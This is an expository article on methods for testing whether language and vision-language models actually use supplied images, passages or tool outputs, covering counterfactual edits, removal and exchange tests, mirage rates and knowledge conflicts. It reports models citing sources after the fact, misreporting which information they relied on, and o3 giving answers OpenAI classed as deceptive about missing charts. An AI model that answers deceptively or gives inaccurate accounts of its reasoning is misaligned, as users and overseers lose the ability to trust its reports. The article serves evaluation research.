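# Testing whether a model's answers are driven by the evidence it was given

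## What it means for evidence to drive an answer

Language models often answer questions about material supplied with the question, such as a photograph, a retrieved document or the output of a search tool. A correct answer does not prove that the model used the material, because the model may have already known the answer or guessed it. Researchers test whether the model used the material by changing it to support a different answer, asking the same question again and seeing whether the model's answer changes to match.

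If a model is shown a photograph of a dog and asked how many legs the animal has, the correct answer of "four" doesn't show whether it used the photograph, since it would probably have answered "four" without one. If the photograph is edited so that the dog plainly has five legs, "five" is good evidence that the image made a difference, and "four" shows that the answer did not follow the image. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, ran this test on 68 mammals with a fifth leg and 23 birds with a third. Five leading models of the time made no mistakes on a set of unaltered pictures, but they counted correctly 2.12% of the time on the animals with an extra leg.

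The same thing happens with text. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) asked a model whom the US fought in World War 1 and gave it a passage stating that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917. The model answered "Germany". When they replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" in the passage, the model still answered "Germany".

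*Supplied evidence* is the image, document or tool output that a model receives with the question. *Stored knowledge*, or the *prior*, is what the model would answer from training alone, and the *closed-book answer* is the answer it gives without supplied evidence. A *counterfactual stimulus*, such as the five-legged dog, is evidence altered to support a different answer from the one stored knowledge gives. A *conflict item* pairs a question with such a stimulus. For the dog, "five" is the *evidence-consistent answer* and "four" is the *prior-consistent answer*. A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text.

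A model acquires stored knowledge in training, which adjusts its weights so that it predicts a very large body of text. The weights come to store facts that recur in the text. VLMs acquire much of their knowledge this way too, because developers build them either by joining an image encoder to a language model trained on text alone, or by training on text and images together. A VLM may therefore store the fact that the US flag has 50 stars without having learned it from any picture. When Vo and colleagues added the subject's name, such as "Adidas", to the altered pictures, counting accuracy fell by a further 2 to 6 points, which is a sign that the stored knowledge came from text.

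The model receives supplied evidence only when someone asks the question, and this evidence does not change the model's weights. An image encoder turns a picture into vectors, which the model processes together with the words of the question. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches passages and the system adds them to the prompt. An agent, a model that works in steps and calls tools, receives each tool's output as further input. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose history contains the question, every action so far and everything the tools have returned. The model therefore uses the evidence and its prior in the same computation, and the finished answer does not show which of them determined it.

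### The causal question

To find out, one holds the question *q* fixed, replaces the evidence *e* with altered evidence *e′*, and compares

p(answer | q, e) with p(answer | q, e′),

where p is the probability that the model assigns to each possible answer. If everything else stays the same, a difference between the two must come from the evidence. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, describe the same aim as measuring the causal effect of one part of the input on the model.

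The comparison is between probabilities because the top answer alone can hide an effect. *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a context that lowers the probability of an answer from 95% to 51%. The model's first choice is the same as before, yet the context has moved it a long way. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measure such shifts with a persuasion score, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's answers with and without a context *c*:

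Σ p(a | c, q) · log [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ], summed over all answers *a*.

A score of zero means that the context did not change the model's answer probabilities. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Ireland, the context says it is Rome, and the probability of "Dublin" falls from 0.95 without the context to 0.51 with it. If one other answer has all the remaining probability, the score is about 0.80 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

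That number is the same whether the probability went to "Rome" or "Paris", which is a serious problem if the aim is to learn whether the model followed the context. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, therefore score movement towards a chosen target. In the simplest version, the score is the rise in the target's probability, so it runs from −1 to 1. With "Rome" as the target, the example scores +0.44 if the probability went to "Rome" and 0 if it went to "Paris". Both scores compare a context with no context, but the same arithmetic can compare *e* with *e′*.

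From here one can say what it takes for evidence to drive an answer:

1. The answer changes when *e′* replaces *e*.
2. It changes towards the answer that *e′* supports.
3. It does not change when the edit touches only an irrelevant detail.

Checking only whether the answer changes is too weak a test, because an edit can confuse the model. Longpre and colleagues tested only questions their models had answered correctly from the original passage. After the substitution, the models often gave a third answer that matched neither the old one nor the new one, and was usually wrong. The passage clearly affected those answers, but that is not enough to show that the models read it correctly.

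The condition about irrelevant details rules out a different kind of accident. A VLM that added one to its usual count whenever a picture looked odd would answer "five" for the edited dog and pass the first two conditions. It would also answer "five" for a normal dog on purple grass, and only that second picture would reveal the problem.

Both ideas are also used outside evidence tests. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted them from software testing. A *directional expectation test* makes an edit that should change the output in a known way, and an *invariance test* makes one that should leave it unchanged. When they tested Google's commercial sentiment classifier on tweets about airlines, adding a negative phrase such as "You are lame" made the predicted sentiment noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases, and swapping one place name for another changed the prediction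 in 20.8%. For question answering, Du and colleagues found that contexts that mention the subject of the question shift a model's answers more than contexts that do not. For open questions, this held in 95 to 100% of the 122 topics, depending on the model. This is the right pattern, but it does not show that irrelevant contexts leave the answers unchanged.

Replacing the evidence and removing it can lead to different verdicts on the same item. A model might answer "four" with no picture, "four" for the ordinary dog and "five" for the edited one. Comparing the two pictures shows that the answer depends on the image, but comparing the ordinary picture with no picture shows no effect. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) use removal in *Did the Model Use That?* They count a piece of information as influential if the model gives the answer it points to when the information is present, and gives that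 answer at most once in four tries without it. They note that this definition counts information as non-influential if it merely reinforces what the model would have answered anyway. The definition is reasonable, but it makes "influential" mean that the answer needed the information, which is narrower than the answer being responsive to it.

### Correct, cited and explained answers

A correct answer may not be driven by the evidence, though people easily confuse the two. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, separated them with three versions of 50 simple questions. In one version, the text agreed with what ChatGPT already knew (Mary Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights). In another, it contradicted that knowledge (she fought for immigrants' rights). In the last, it concerned an invented people, the Zogloxians, about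 whom no model could know anything. Every model scored at or near the maximum on the agreeing texts, but those answers could have come from either the text or prior knowledge. On the contradicting texts, GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 with one of two prompts, fell below 70 out of 100 on a measure of word overlap with the right answer. All the models did almost perfectly on the Zogloxian texts, so they could evidently read sentences of this kind, and the lower scores came from the conflict with what they already knew.

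*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap with images. GPT-5 answered 78.3% of questions correctly on ordinary pictures and 46.7% on altered ones. The prompts reminded the model of the usual fact before asking, which makes this a harsher test than a plain question. Such a drop doesn't show whether the model failed to perceive the alteration or perceived it but still answered from stored knowledge.

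An answer can also follow the evidence and be wrong, if the evidence is false. Whether a model should follow the evidence depends on the task. Nguyen and colleagues use the example of a text claiming that Tagalog is now the most spoken language in Austria. A summary should report the claim, while a critique should draw on what the model already knows. A reader who answers "Germany" after seeing the Taiwan passage may have good reasons too. These tests measure *evidence sensitivity*, meaning how far and in which direction the answer moves when only the evidence changes. Showing that more sensitivity would be better requires a separate argument.

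A model can cite a document that had no effect on its answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation *faithful* only if the document is among those the system retrieved, supports the statement and causally affected it. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany might be given a document stating that it is Berlin. The model could take the answer from the document and cite it, or it could answer from its training and then cite the document because it matches. The output would be the same in both cases. Wallat and colleagues call the second case *post-rationalization* and found it in up to 57% of citations in their experiment.

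Khan and Bhuyan (2026) later reproduced the study in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* and got a lower figure. They took four words from a model's answer, added them to a passage it had not cited, and ran the question again. In one case, the model had named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary. The citation moved to the altered passage for 9 to 15% of cited sentences on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 2.9% on a set built from web pages. These results are not directly comparable with the original figure, because Khan and Bhuyan used a much smaller model and counted every case, while the original study counted only cases where the added words reappeared in the new answer. Even if a citation does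 not move in this test, the model may still have chosen it after settling on the answer.

Asking models what they relied on does not work well either. Zhou and colleagues had eleven frontier models end each answer with a line naming the information it depended on, or "none", then checked that line with the removal test, which shows whether the answer changes when the information is taken out. When the information was a user's suggestion, the models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on a scale where guessing scores 0.50. Most of the models rarely named a suggestion that had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini named it in 71% of those cases, but also in 65% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference.

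Explanations raise the same problem. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates *plausibility*, how convincing an explanation is to people, from *faithfulness*, how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. Its example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's reasoning. A VLM can likewise write that it sees two front legs and two hind legs without using the image of the dog. According to research reviewed in *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), models can settle on an answer before they generate the reasoning meant to support it. Researchers have no agreed way to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls it an open problem because different tests rest on different assumptions and can reach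 different conclusions. Tests that change the evidence at least avoid relying on the model's account of itself.

### From question shortcuts to knowledge conflicts

The method grew out of a problem with early datasets for visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering questions about pictures. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot et al., 2016) showed that questions in a popular dataset could often be answered correctly without the pictures. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%. This was partly because people had written the questions while looking at the images, so they tended to ask about a clock tower, for example, only when there was one.

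*Yin and Yang* (2015) had already tried a remedy on clipart, asking workers to rearrange a scene until the answer to a yes-or-no question flipped. Goyal and colleagues extended the idea to photographs by showing workers 24 similar pictures and asking them to pick one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. The strongest model they tested, trained on the old data, fell from 60.36% on the old questions to 54.22% on the balanced set. A model that saw only the question fell from 48.21% to 41.40%. The first model's drop is more informative because, as Elazar and colleagues point out, a question-only model's success proves that a dataset contains shortcuts, but not that a model given the full input uses them.

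*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) kept the pictures unchanged but redistributed the questions so that the common answers in training were no longer common in the test. The most common answer to sports questions, for example, was "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. Accuracy for the same type of model fell from 60.97% to 34.39%. This is strong evidence that the models relied on answer frequencies, but it comes from accuracy over a whole dataset, not from comparing answers to one question under two versions of the evidence.

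In both cases the prior was mostly a quirk of the training set, which a better-balanced dataset could weaken. Longpre and colleagues studied knowledge that a model has already learned in training, and called a clash between that knowledge and a supplied passage a *knowledge conflict*. They turned a question, answer and passage (q, a, c) into (q, a′, c′) by replacing the answer with a new name wherever it appeared in the passage. Photographs were harder to alter in this way. The workers in Goyal and colleagues' study had found no suitable picture for 22% of the questions, including one about the colour of a banana, which needed a picture of a banana that was not yellow. By 2025 image generators could make pictures that the photo collection lacked, and Vo and colleagues used one to add the extra legs to their animals.

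## Removing the evidence or exchanging it for another item's

The quickest way to check whether a model needs its evidence is to withhold it and count how many questions the model still answers correctly. Another quick check is to give the model the evidence from a different question. Researchers can run both checks on thousands of items because nobody has to edit a picture or rewrite a passage.

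### Accuracy without the evidence

The removal test began with *partial-input baselines*, models trained on only part of each item. A common case is natural language inference (NLI), where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The task makes no sense without the premise, yet when Elazar and colleagues trained a model on only the hypotheses of MNLI, a large NLI dataset, it chose the right label 61.66% of the time, against 35.4% for always giving the most common label. The wording of a hypothesis can reveal its label. For example, people asked to write contradicting sentences tend to use words such as "no" and "sleeping".

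If a model follows instructions, the tester can leave the image out of the prompt instead of training a second model. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) uses four versions of each multiple-choice prompt: with the image and the question, with only the question, with only the image, and with neither. All four include the answer options, so the last version tests how often the model can answer correctly from the options alone.

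Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, removed the images from two sets of medical questions. GPT-5's score fell from 80.89% to 67.56% on questions from the New England Journal of Medicine, but only from 86.59% to 82.91% on questions from the journal JAMA. Many of the JAMA questions may describe the case so fully that the image adds little.

Gu and colleagues then picked 175 NEJM questions for which clinicians agreed that the image was necessary. GPT-5 still got 37.71% of these right without the image, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing. To find out why, they replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. This should make the questions easier, and accuracy with the image did rise, from 66.3% to 90.9%. Without the image, accuracy fell to 20%. GPT-5 had apparently beaten chance by relying on familiar combinations of question and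 options, possibly because its training data included the published questions.

GPT-4o scored 3.4% on the same 175 questions without images because it often refused to answer. Refusals can therefore cause a low score after the evidence is removed, so a tester should count them separately from wrong answers.

### Answers about images nobody supplied

Many models describe a missing picture when asked about it, although refusing would be sensible. The researchers who named this behaviour a *mirage* in 2026 wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions covering 20 categories such as chest X-rays, licence plates and bird species. They sent each question with no image and no hint that one was missing. GPT-5 judged whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The *mirage rate* is the share of responses that did neither.

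The answers could be very specific. Gemini 3 Pro read a Texas licence plate as BYR 3342 and counted ninety-eight people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) counted confident answers given without a relevant image and found mirage rates between 57.3% and 75.0% across 14 VLMs and ten kinds of visual question.

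These rates depend heavily on the prompt and on training. In the Phantom-0 tests, telling models to base their statements on the visual evidence, when there was none, raised the rate for nearly all of them. According to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI trained the model on requests with important content removed and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do the task. On a benchmark of questions about charts, with all the charts removed, OpenAI classified 9% of responses from GPT-5's reasoning model as deceptive, compared with 87% for its earlier model o3.

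A mirage can also be correct. The *mirage score* measures how much of a model's benchmark accuracy survives without images:

mirage score = (accuracy without images / accuracy with images) × 100%.

The mirage score averaged 70–80% over four frontier models and six benchmarks. On MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscopy questions, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with images and 43.8% (456 of 1,042 questions) without them. Its mirage score is the second accuracy divided by the first, or 71%. Some of this is luck, since random choice among five options would score 20% without images, giving a mirage score of 33%. Subtracting 20 points from both accuracies lowers GPT-5.1's mirage score to 57%.

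Testers often tell the model that there is no image and ask for its best guess. In the Phantom-0 study, GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks with this prompt than when the missing image wasn't mentioned. The researchers suggest that a model that assumes an image exists draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark that it does not use when told to guess. That may be right, but the guessing prompt also asked the model to write out its reasons, so the prompts differed in more than one way. Either way, the result depends on the prompt, and asking for a guess may underestimate how many questions a model can answer without the image.

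The same researchers also trained a partial-input baseline, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Its training data was 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out test questions, it outscored human radiologists and all the frontier VLMs in the comparison. It had an advantage over the radiologists because it was trained on thousands of questions written in the same way. But it had no access to the X-rays, so the benchmark's text must contain enough clues for a model to outscore radiologists without them.

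*B-Clean* uses removal to filter a benchmark. Every model in the comparison answers every question without images. The tester deletes each question that at least one model got right, and the models then answer the remaining questions with images. An optional step deletes questions that a specially trained text-only model can answer. The researchers applied B-Clean, without the optional step, to three benchmarks and three models: GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. It deleted 74 to 77% of the questions. MicroVQA shrank from 1,042 to 240 questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on it fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. The ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks.

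Chance could account for a good part of the deletions. If *n* models guess independently among *k* options, the probability that at least one of them is right is

1 − (1 − 1/*k*)ⁿ,

which is 49% for three models and five options. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, applied the same rule with five models to questions from ten domains. It flagged 61.0% of the multiple-choice questions, but pure guessing would have flagged 69.9%. Among open-ended questions other than yes-or-no ones, where a lucky guess is unlikely, it flagged 17.5%. That last figure is a better guide to how many questions the models could really answer from the text.

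The accuracy that remains after filtering is also hard to interpret. Questions that models can answer without images are probably easier in general, so even a model that used every image would score lower on the remaining questions. GPT-5.1's 15.4% is below the 20% expected from random choice. This can happen because the filter keeps only questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image, and if it repeats the same answer with the image, it is wrong again. The paper that introduced B-Clean recommends using the scores only to compare the models that took part in the filtering.

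### Why surviving accuracy does not show that a model ignores the image

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly without the images and 90 with them. It might use the image only when the text is not enough. Or it might use the image every time and, on 70 questions, reach the same answer it would have guessed without it. Both behaviors would produce the same two scores, so removing the images cannot show which one occurred.

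In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether a model trained on data with shortcuts still uses its evidence. They chose items that were likely to contain shortcuts because simple models had labelled them correctly, then edited the context by hand so that the right label changed. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise about a girl in a lush green field. When they moved the girl to the Sahara, the premise implied the hypothesis. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would have kept the old label.

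They made 600 such items and gave them to RoBERTa, a language model they had trained on the full, unedited data, including its shortcuts. It gave the new label in 75 to 90% of cases for most kinds of change, but in only 42% when the label changed from "neutral" to "entailment". So the model had learned to use the premise even though it could often have answered correctly without it, but it did not use the premise reliably.

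There is still a reason to suspect that some models ignore images. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, the average of −log *p*(correct answer). Ahmed and colleagues compare the lowest loss a model can reach when it uses the image with the lowest it can reach when it ignores the image. With *A* for the answer, *Q* for the question and *V* for the image, the difference is

H(*A* | *Q*) − H(*A* | *Q*, *V*) = I(*A*; *V* | *Q*).

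H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer, and I is the information the image adds to the question. If the image completely settles a yes-or-no question and the text leaves the answer at 50–50, ignoring the image adds 0.69 nats of loss. If the text already makes one answer 90% likely, ignoring the image adds only 0.33 nats. Training on questions with predictable answers therefore does little to discourage a model from ignoring the image, though this doesn't prove that any particular model ignores it.

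Ahmed and colleagues also suggest that mirages occur because ordinary training data has no missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns to decline and may answer as if it had the image that usually comes with such a question. Consistent with this, when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model further on only correctly matched images, the share of blank or wrong images that it treated as supporting the question rose from 44.7% to 96.4%.

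Mirages may have more than one cause. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *textual biases*, where the model answers from the text alone, from *spurious images*, where it answers from an internal representation of a picture that does not exist. The researchers labelled a response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image, then trained probes (simple classifiers) to predict this label from the model's internal activations. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, a basic probe was right 72% of the time on radiology questions but only about 57% on two other benchmarks, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers suggest that the other benchmarks mix the two kinds of mirage, which makes the label harder to predict.

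They also measured how much the text of a question helps the model find the correct answer *a**:

log *p*(*a** | question) − log *p*(*a** | "What is the answer?").

For a smaller model, Ovis2.5-2B, this averaged 1.20 and 0.30 on the other two benchmarks but −0.41 on the radiology questions. The text made the correct radiology answers less likely, so Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect that mirages there come mostly from spurious images. If so, removing textual clues from a benchmark would not prevent them. The researchers present the split as a hypothesis, and their evidence is correlational. The mirage-like label also covers cases where a model used the image properly but reached the answer it would have guessed anyway.

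### Exchanging the evidence

Removing the evidence also gives the model an unusual kind of input. As Elazar and colleagues point out, a model that has always received two parts may behave oddly when it receives one, whatever the missing part contained. Their Counterfactual Attentiveness Test (CAT) avoids this by exchanging the evidence:

1. Run the model on an original item, such as the premise "The other men shuffled" with the hypothesis "The other men were shuffled around".
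2. Keep the item only if the model's answer differs from the default for unrelated sentences, which in NLI is "neutral". Here the model answers "entailment", so the item stays.
3. Replace the premise with one from a random item in the same dataset, such as "The dog barked", and keep the hypothesis.
4. Run the model again and check whether its answer has changed. It should change, because a barking dog has no bearing on the men.

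*Attentiveness* is the fraction of kept items on which the answer changes. Elazar and colleagues averaged it over five random replacements per item. The same procedure works for a question paired with a passage or an image, with "no answer" as the default.

CAT assumes that randomly paired parts are unrelated. When Elazar and colleagues checked 50 pairs from each dataset by hand, the right answer had changed in 92 to 100% of them. They left out SNLI, an NLI dataset, because "neutral" was the right label for only 70% of the new pairs. Its sentences come from photo captions, and many mention a man or a woman, so two randomly paired sentences could be about the same person.

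The tested models are now old, but the results show that removal and exchange can lead to different conclusions. On MNLI, where a model could often guess the label from the hypothesis alone, attentiveness ranged from 46.9% to 81.8% among models trained for the task. On reading-comprehension datasets, partial-input baselines beat always guessing the most common answer by even wider margins than on MNLI, yet the full-input models had attentiveness above 95%.

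On visual questions, the model BLIP changed 65.1% of its answers when it received another item's image. Not all of the unchanged answers were failures, because the right answer was sometimes the same for both images. The hand check found this in about 4 of 25 pairs with exchanged images, mainly on yes-or-no questions where the answer was still "no".

A model could be accurate but have low attentiveness. GPT-3's attentiveness on MNLI fell from 92.9% with no worked examples in the prompt to 62.0% with three sets of them, while its accuracy rose. When Elazar and colleagues added exchanged pairs, labelled "neutral", to T5-large's training data, its attentiveness rose from 71.5% to 99.7% and its accuracy stayed at 89.3%.

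High attentiveness doesn't prove that the evidence drives a model's answers, because the model only has to notice that the two parts of the input do not belong together. Elazar and colleagues note that a model could score almost perfectly just by checking whether the premise and hypothesis share words. Similarly, a VLM asked for the colour of a banana could check that the picture contains a banana and then answer "yellow" from stored knowledge. It would change its answer whenever the new picture had no banana, and so do well on the test without using the colour in the image.

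A closer replacement makes the test harder to pass. Ahmed and colleagues asked the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model the same questions with a black image, an image from a different domain, and a wrong image from the same domain, such as another patient's X-ray. The model answered as if the image supported the question in 73.9% of cases with the black image, 23.7% with the different domain and 37.5% with the same domain. These rates are probably too high, since the automated judge tended to count more such answers than people did. Close replacements are also harder to score, because another patient's X-ray may allow a good answer to the question. Two human annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 responses to same-domain images, compared with 13 of 140 for black ones.

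Neither removal nor random exchange shows whether a model follows the evidence or its stored knowledge when the two disagree. Removal leaves the model with only stored knowledge, and a random replacement usually supports no answer to the question, so the model has no competing answer to choose. A VLM could do badly without images, change its answer whenever the picture was irrelevant, and still say that a dog with five visible legs has four. Detecting this error requires a conflict item, in which the evidence contradicts stored knowledge.

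## Building evidence that contradicts what the model knows

A tester could build a conflict item from the Mercedes-Benz emblem, a three-pointed star inside a ring. The evidence could be a photograph of a car with the emblem on its bonnet, a passage about the company, or an entry in a database of car makers that an agent can search. In each case, the tester changes the three points to four and asks the model how many points the star has.

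The emblem suits the test because it has one well-known answer, and that answer is a small number. A model may get larger numbers wrong simply because it counts badly. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 VLMs on pictures with altered counts, and accuracy fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more. The altered scene should also be possible, because a model might have separate trouble reasoning about impossible ones. For this reason, *Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses scenes that are rare but real, such as a square watermelon.

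### Measuring the prior

The tester next checks that the model would answer "three" without the evidence. For the passage and the database, it is enough to ask, "How many points does the star in the Mercedes-Benz emblem have?" The photograph case is harder to check because the question refers to "this car", and without the photograph the model can't identify the make.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, replaced each picture with a caption to test whether a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model leans towards the usual directions when it says which way an object faces. Given only captions such as "A girl carrying an umbrella", the model named the right direction for 42.1% of ordinary pictures. For pictures edited so that the object faced up or down, it was right 2.7% of the time, well below the 16.7% expected from guessing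 among six directions. So the model did lean towards the usual directions.

A model's prior is whatever it believes, true or false. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, asked models closed-book questions and had them write a passage supporting each answer. GPT-4 was wrong on 48.7% of the questions in PopQA, a factual dataset built from Wikidata, and the researchers kept those questions. In one case, the model named the wrong producer of the film *The Cardinal*, so the passage written to contradict its answer named the right one.

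A single answer doesn't show that a model's belief is firm, so Xie and colleagues gave each model the passage it had written to support its answer and asked the question again. They dropped the questions where the answer changed, which were 2.3% to 16.6% of the PopQA questions, depending on the model.

*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) used a stricter filter. It asked each model whether each candidate answer was correct, in several wordings, and kept the question only if the model always accepted the same answer and rejected the alternative. Requiring a rejection matters because models tend to say yes to whichever answer the question suggests. From a pool of about 13,700 questions, this left 6,217 for Qwen2.5-7B but only 177 for OLMo2-7B, a model of about the same size. The filter makes each item more trustworthy, but the two models answer largely different questions, so their scores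 are hard to compare.

Sun, Bai and Dredze recorded only the model's most likely answer to each prompt. This method cannot distinguish a model that gives "three" with probability 0.55 from one that gives it with probability 0.99. A tester can tell them apart by asking each model 20 times and sampling its answers at random according to their probabilities. The first model will answer "three" about 11 times and the second almost every time.

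If the model's probabilities are available, the tester can read its confidence directly. Ma and colleagues treat a multiple-choice answer as a guess if every option has a probability below 65%. When they asked a small Qwen model for the date of the spring equinox, it chose the right date, but probably by luck, since its probabilities for the four options ranged from 20.8% to 28.3%.

Testers must also decide whether the model may decline to answer. Xie and colleagues discarded "Unknown" answers, which made up 11% of ChatGPT's responses on PopQA. Ma and colleagues instead tell the model to guess if it cannot see an image. Forcing a guess produces an answer for every item, including those where the model has no real prior. Letting the model abstain removes many of those items, but a cautious model may also decline questions it could answer correctly. A sensible compromise is to force a guess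 and keep only the answers that meet a minimum confidence.

Without checking that a model knows a fact, a test can mistake ignorance for following the evidence. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models a false statement followed by a question about the same fact. When the statement named the wrong author of a book, small models almost never answered with the right one, as if they were following the statement. But without the false statement, the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters named the right author 0% of the time, so they had no stored answer that could compete with the false one.

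### Why one prior does not fit every model

Models do not all expect the same answer, though many benchmarks assume without checking that they do. Ma and colleagues compared the answers that six models gave without images and found agreement below 80%. They also found that models could answer more than 15% of the items in existing benchmarks correctly without the image, although the designers had chosen correct answers that were meant to be surprising.

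They give three reasons for these correct answers:

- **Luck.** The model has no strong prior and happens to choose the right option.
- **Poor wording.** "What is unusual about the color of the rose in this image?" hints that the answer isn't red. "What color is the watermelon?" doesn't specify the flesh or the rind.
- **An unusual prior.** The model already believes the supposedly surprising answer. Asked for the colour of a dolphin, Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave a high probability to "pink".

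Assuming that all models share the same prior leads to wrong verdicts. Suppose a benchmark shows a pink dolphin and assumes that every model expects grey. A model that already believes dolphins are pink will answer "pink", and the benchmark will credit it with following the picture, although the picture matched its prior. A model that believes dolphins are blue may answer "blue", and the benchmark will record a random mistake, although the model followed its prior.

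Ma and colleagues therefore first ask each model every question without the image and remove the items it answers correctly. On their own benchmark of 4,500 items, this removed 22 items for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 381 for the smallest model tested. But the procedure treats any other answer as the model's prior, even if it was close to a random guess. Guessing also affects the agreement figure, since two models without firm beliefs will often guess differently. Agreement below 80% therefore doesn't mean the models hold different firm beliefs about more than a fifth of the items. Adding a confidence threshold to the filter would address this.

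### Editing text

The simplest way to alter a passage is *entity substitution*, which replaces the name or number that answers the question. Longpre and colleagues automated it. Their software picked out questions whose answers were people, dates, numbers, organisations or places, and edited the passages. One passage described the gates of heaven, guarded by Saint Peter. They used four kinds of replacement:

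- *Corpus substitution* uses another answer of the same type from the dataset, such as the fashion designer Mary Quant.
- *Type-swap substitution* uses an answer of a different type, such as the United Nations.
- *Popularity substitution* uses someone with a chosen level of fame, measured by Wikipedia page views, such as John Wayne.
- *Alias substitution* uses another name for the same person, such as Simon Peter, so the right answer doesn't really change.

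In results from 2021, a model trained on a set of news questions still gave the original answer in up to 75% of cases after corpus substitution. A model trained on Google search questions did so in up to 20%, but it rarely gave the new answer more than half the time. Larger models gave the original answer more often. These models were trained specifically for question answering, though, and adding substituted passages to the training data almost stopped them from returning to the original answer.

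Models may have kept their original answers partly because of how the passages were edited. For example, a passage might state that the Mercedes-Benz emblem "is a three-pointed star, standing for engines on land, on water and in the air". If the tester changes only "three" to "four", the passage still lists three places. A model that answers "three" could be ignoring the passage or following the rest of it. Xie and colleagues point to the same weakness in a passage that made London the capital of the USA but still mentioned the Washington Monument. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) notes that substitution can also damage the grammar.

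Xie and colleagues instead had ChatGPT write a new passage supporting the false answer. They first chose a false answer of the same type as the original, such as Jeff Dean in place of Demis Hassabis as chief scientist of Google DeepMind. A separate model then checked that the passage supported the false answer, and it was right on 99% of the 200 examples the researchers reviewed. Models accepted these passages far more readily than passages made by substitution.

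The rewritten passage is more coherent, but it's no longer a small edit. One passage supported the false claim that Néma was the capital of the Kingdom of France by citing the French government's official website. If a model accepts that claim, the cause could be the claim itself or the invented authority behind it. For a fairer comparison, the model that wrote the false passage can also write one in the same style supporting the original answer. For the emblem, a tester could also change only what the new number requires and add "on rails" to the list.

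### Inventing a subject

A tester can also avoid the model's prior knowledge by asking about an invented subject, as Basmov and colleagues did with the Zogloxians. If the model answers wrongly, it probably misread the text it was given.

All the models did much worse when the text was hypothetical, a weakness that conflict items would have hidden. In one example, the Zogloxians would have fought for women's rights if their society had been progressive. That leaves open what they really fought for, but models often answered "women's rights". When the hypothetical text contradicted a real fact, most models gave the right response more often, but for the wrong reason, because the contradiction itself made them more likely to decline to answer.

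A low score on questions where the evidence contradicts what the model knows doesn't prove that the model answered from stored knowledge, because it may have refused to answer. When Basmov and colleagues checked the errors on simple contradicting statements, 93% were refusals and only 7% were answers from stored knowledge.

A passage about an invented subject doesn't conflict with anything the model knows. A passage about the four-pointed star of an imaginary car maker can show whether a model reads the number correctly, but it can't show whether the model would choose the passage over its memory. The model can also still have expectations about an invented subject. If asked what an unknown people fought for, it might guess "freedom", so it is still useful to ask the question closed-book, without the passage.

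### Editing pictures

Image generators can now make most of the edits that a conflict item needs. Alzahrani and colleagues first generated an ordinary picture, such as a cat with one tail. They then told the same generator to change the number of tails and keep the viewpoint, lighting and background. People checked every pair, and the researchers regenerated any that failed, producing 554 pairs. Models gave the usual number for 64–67% of pictures with parts removed, compared with 22–36% of those with parts added, so a test should include both kinds of edit.

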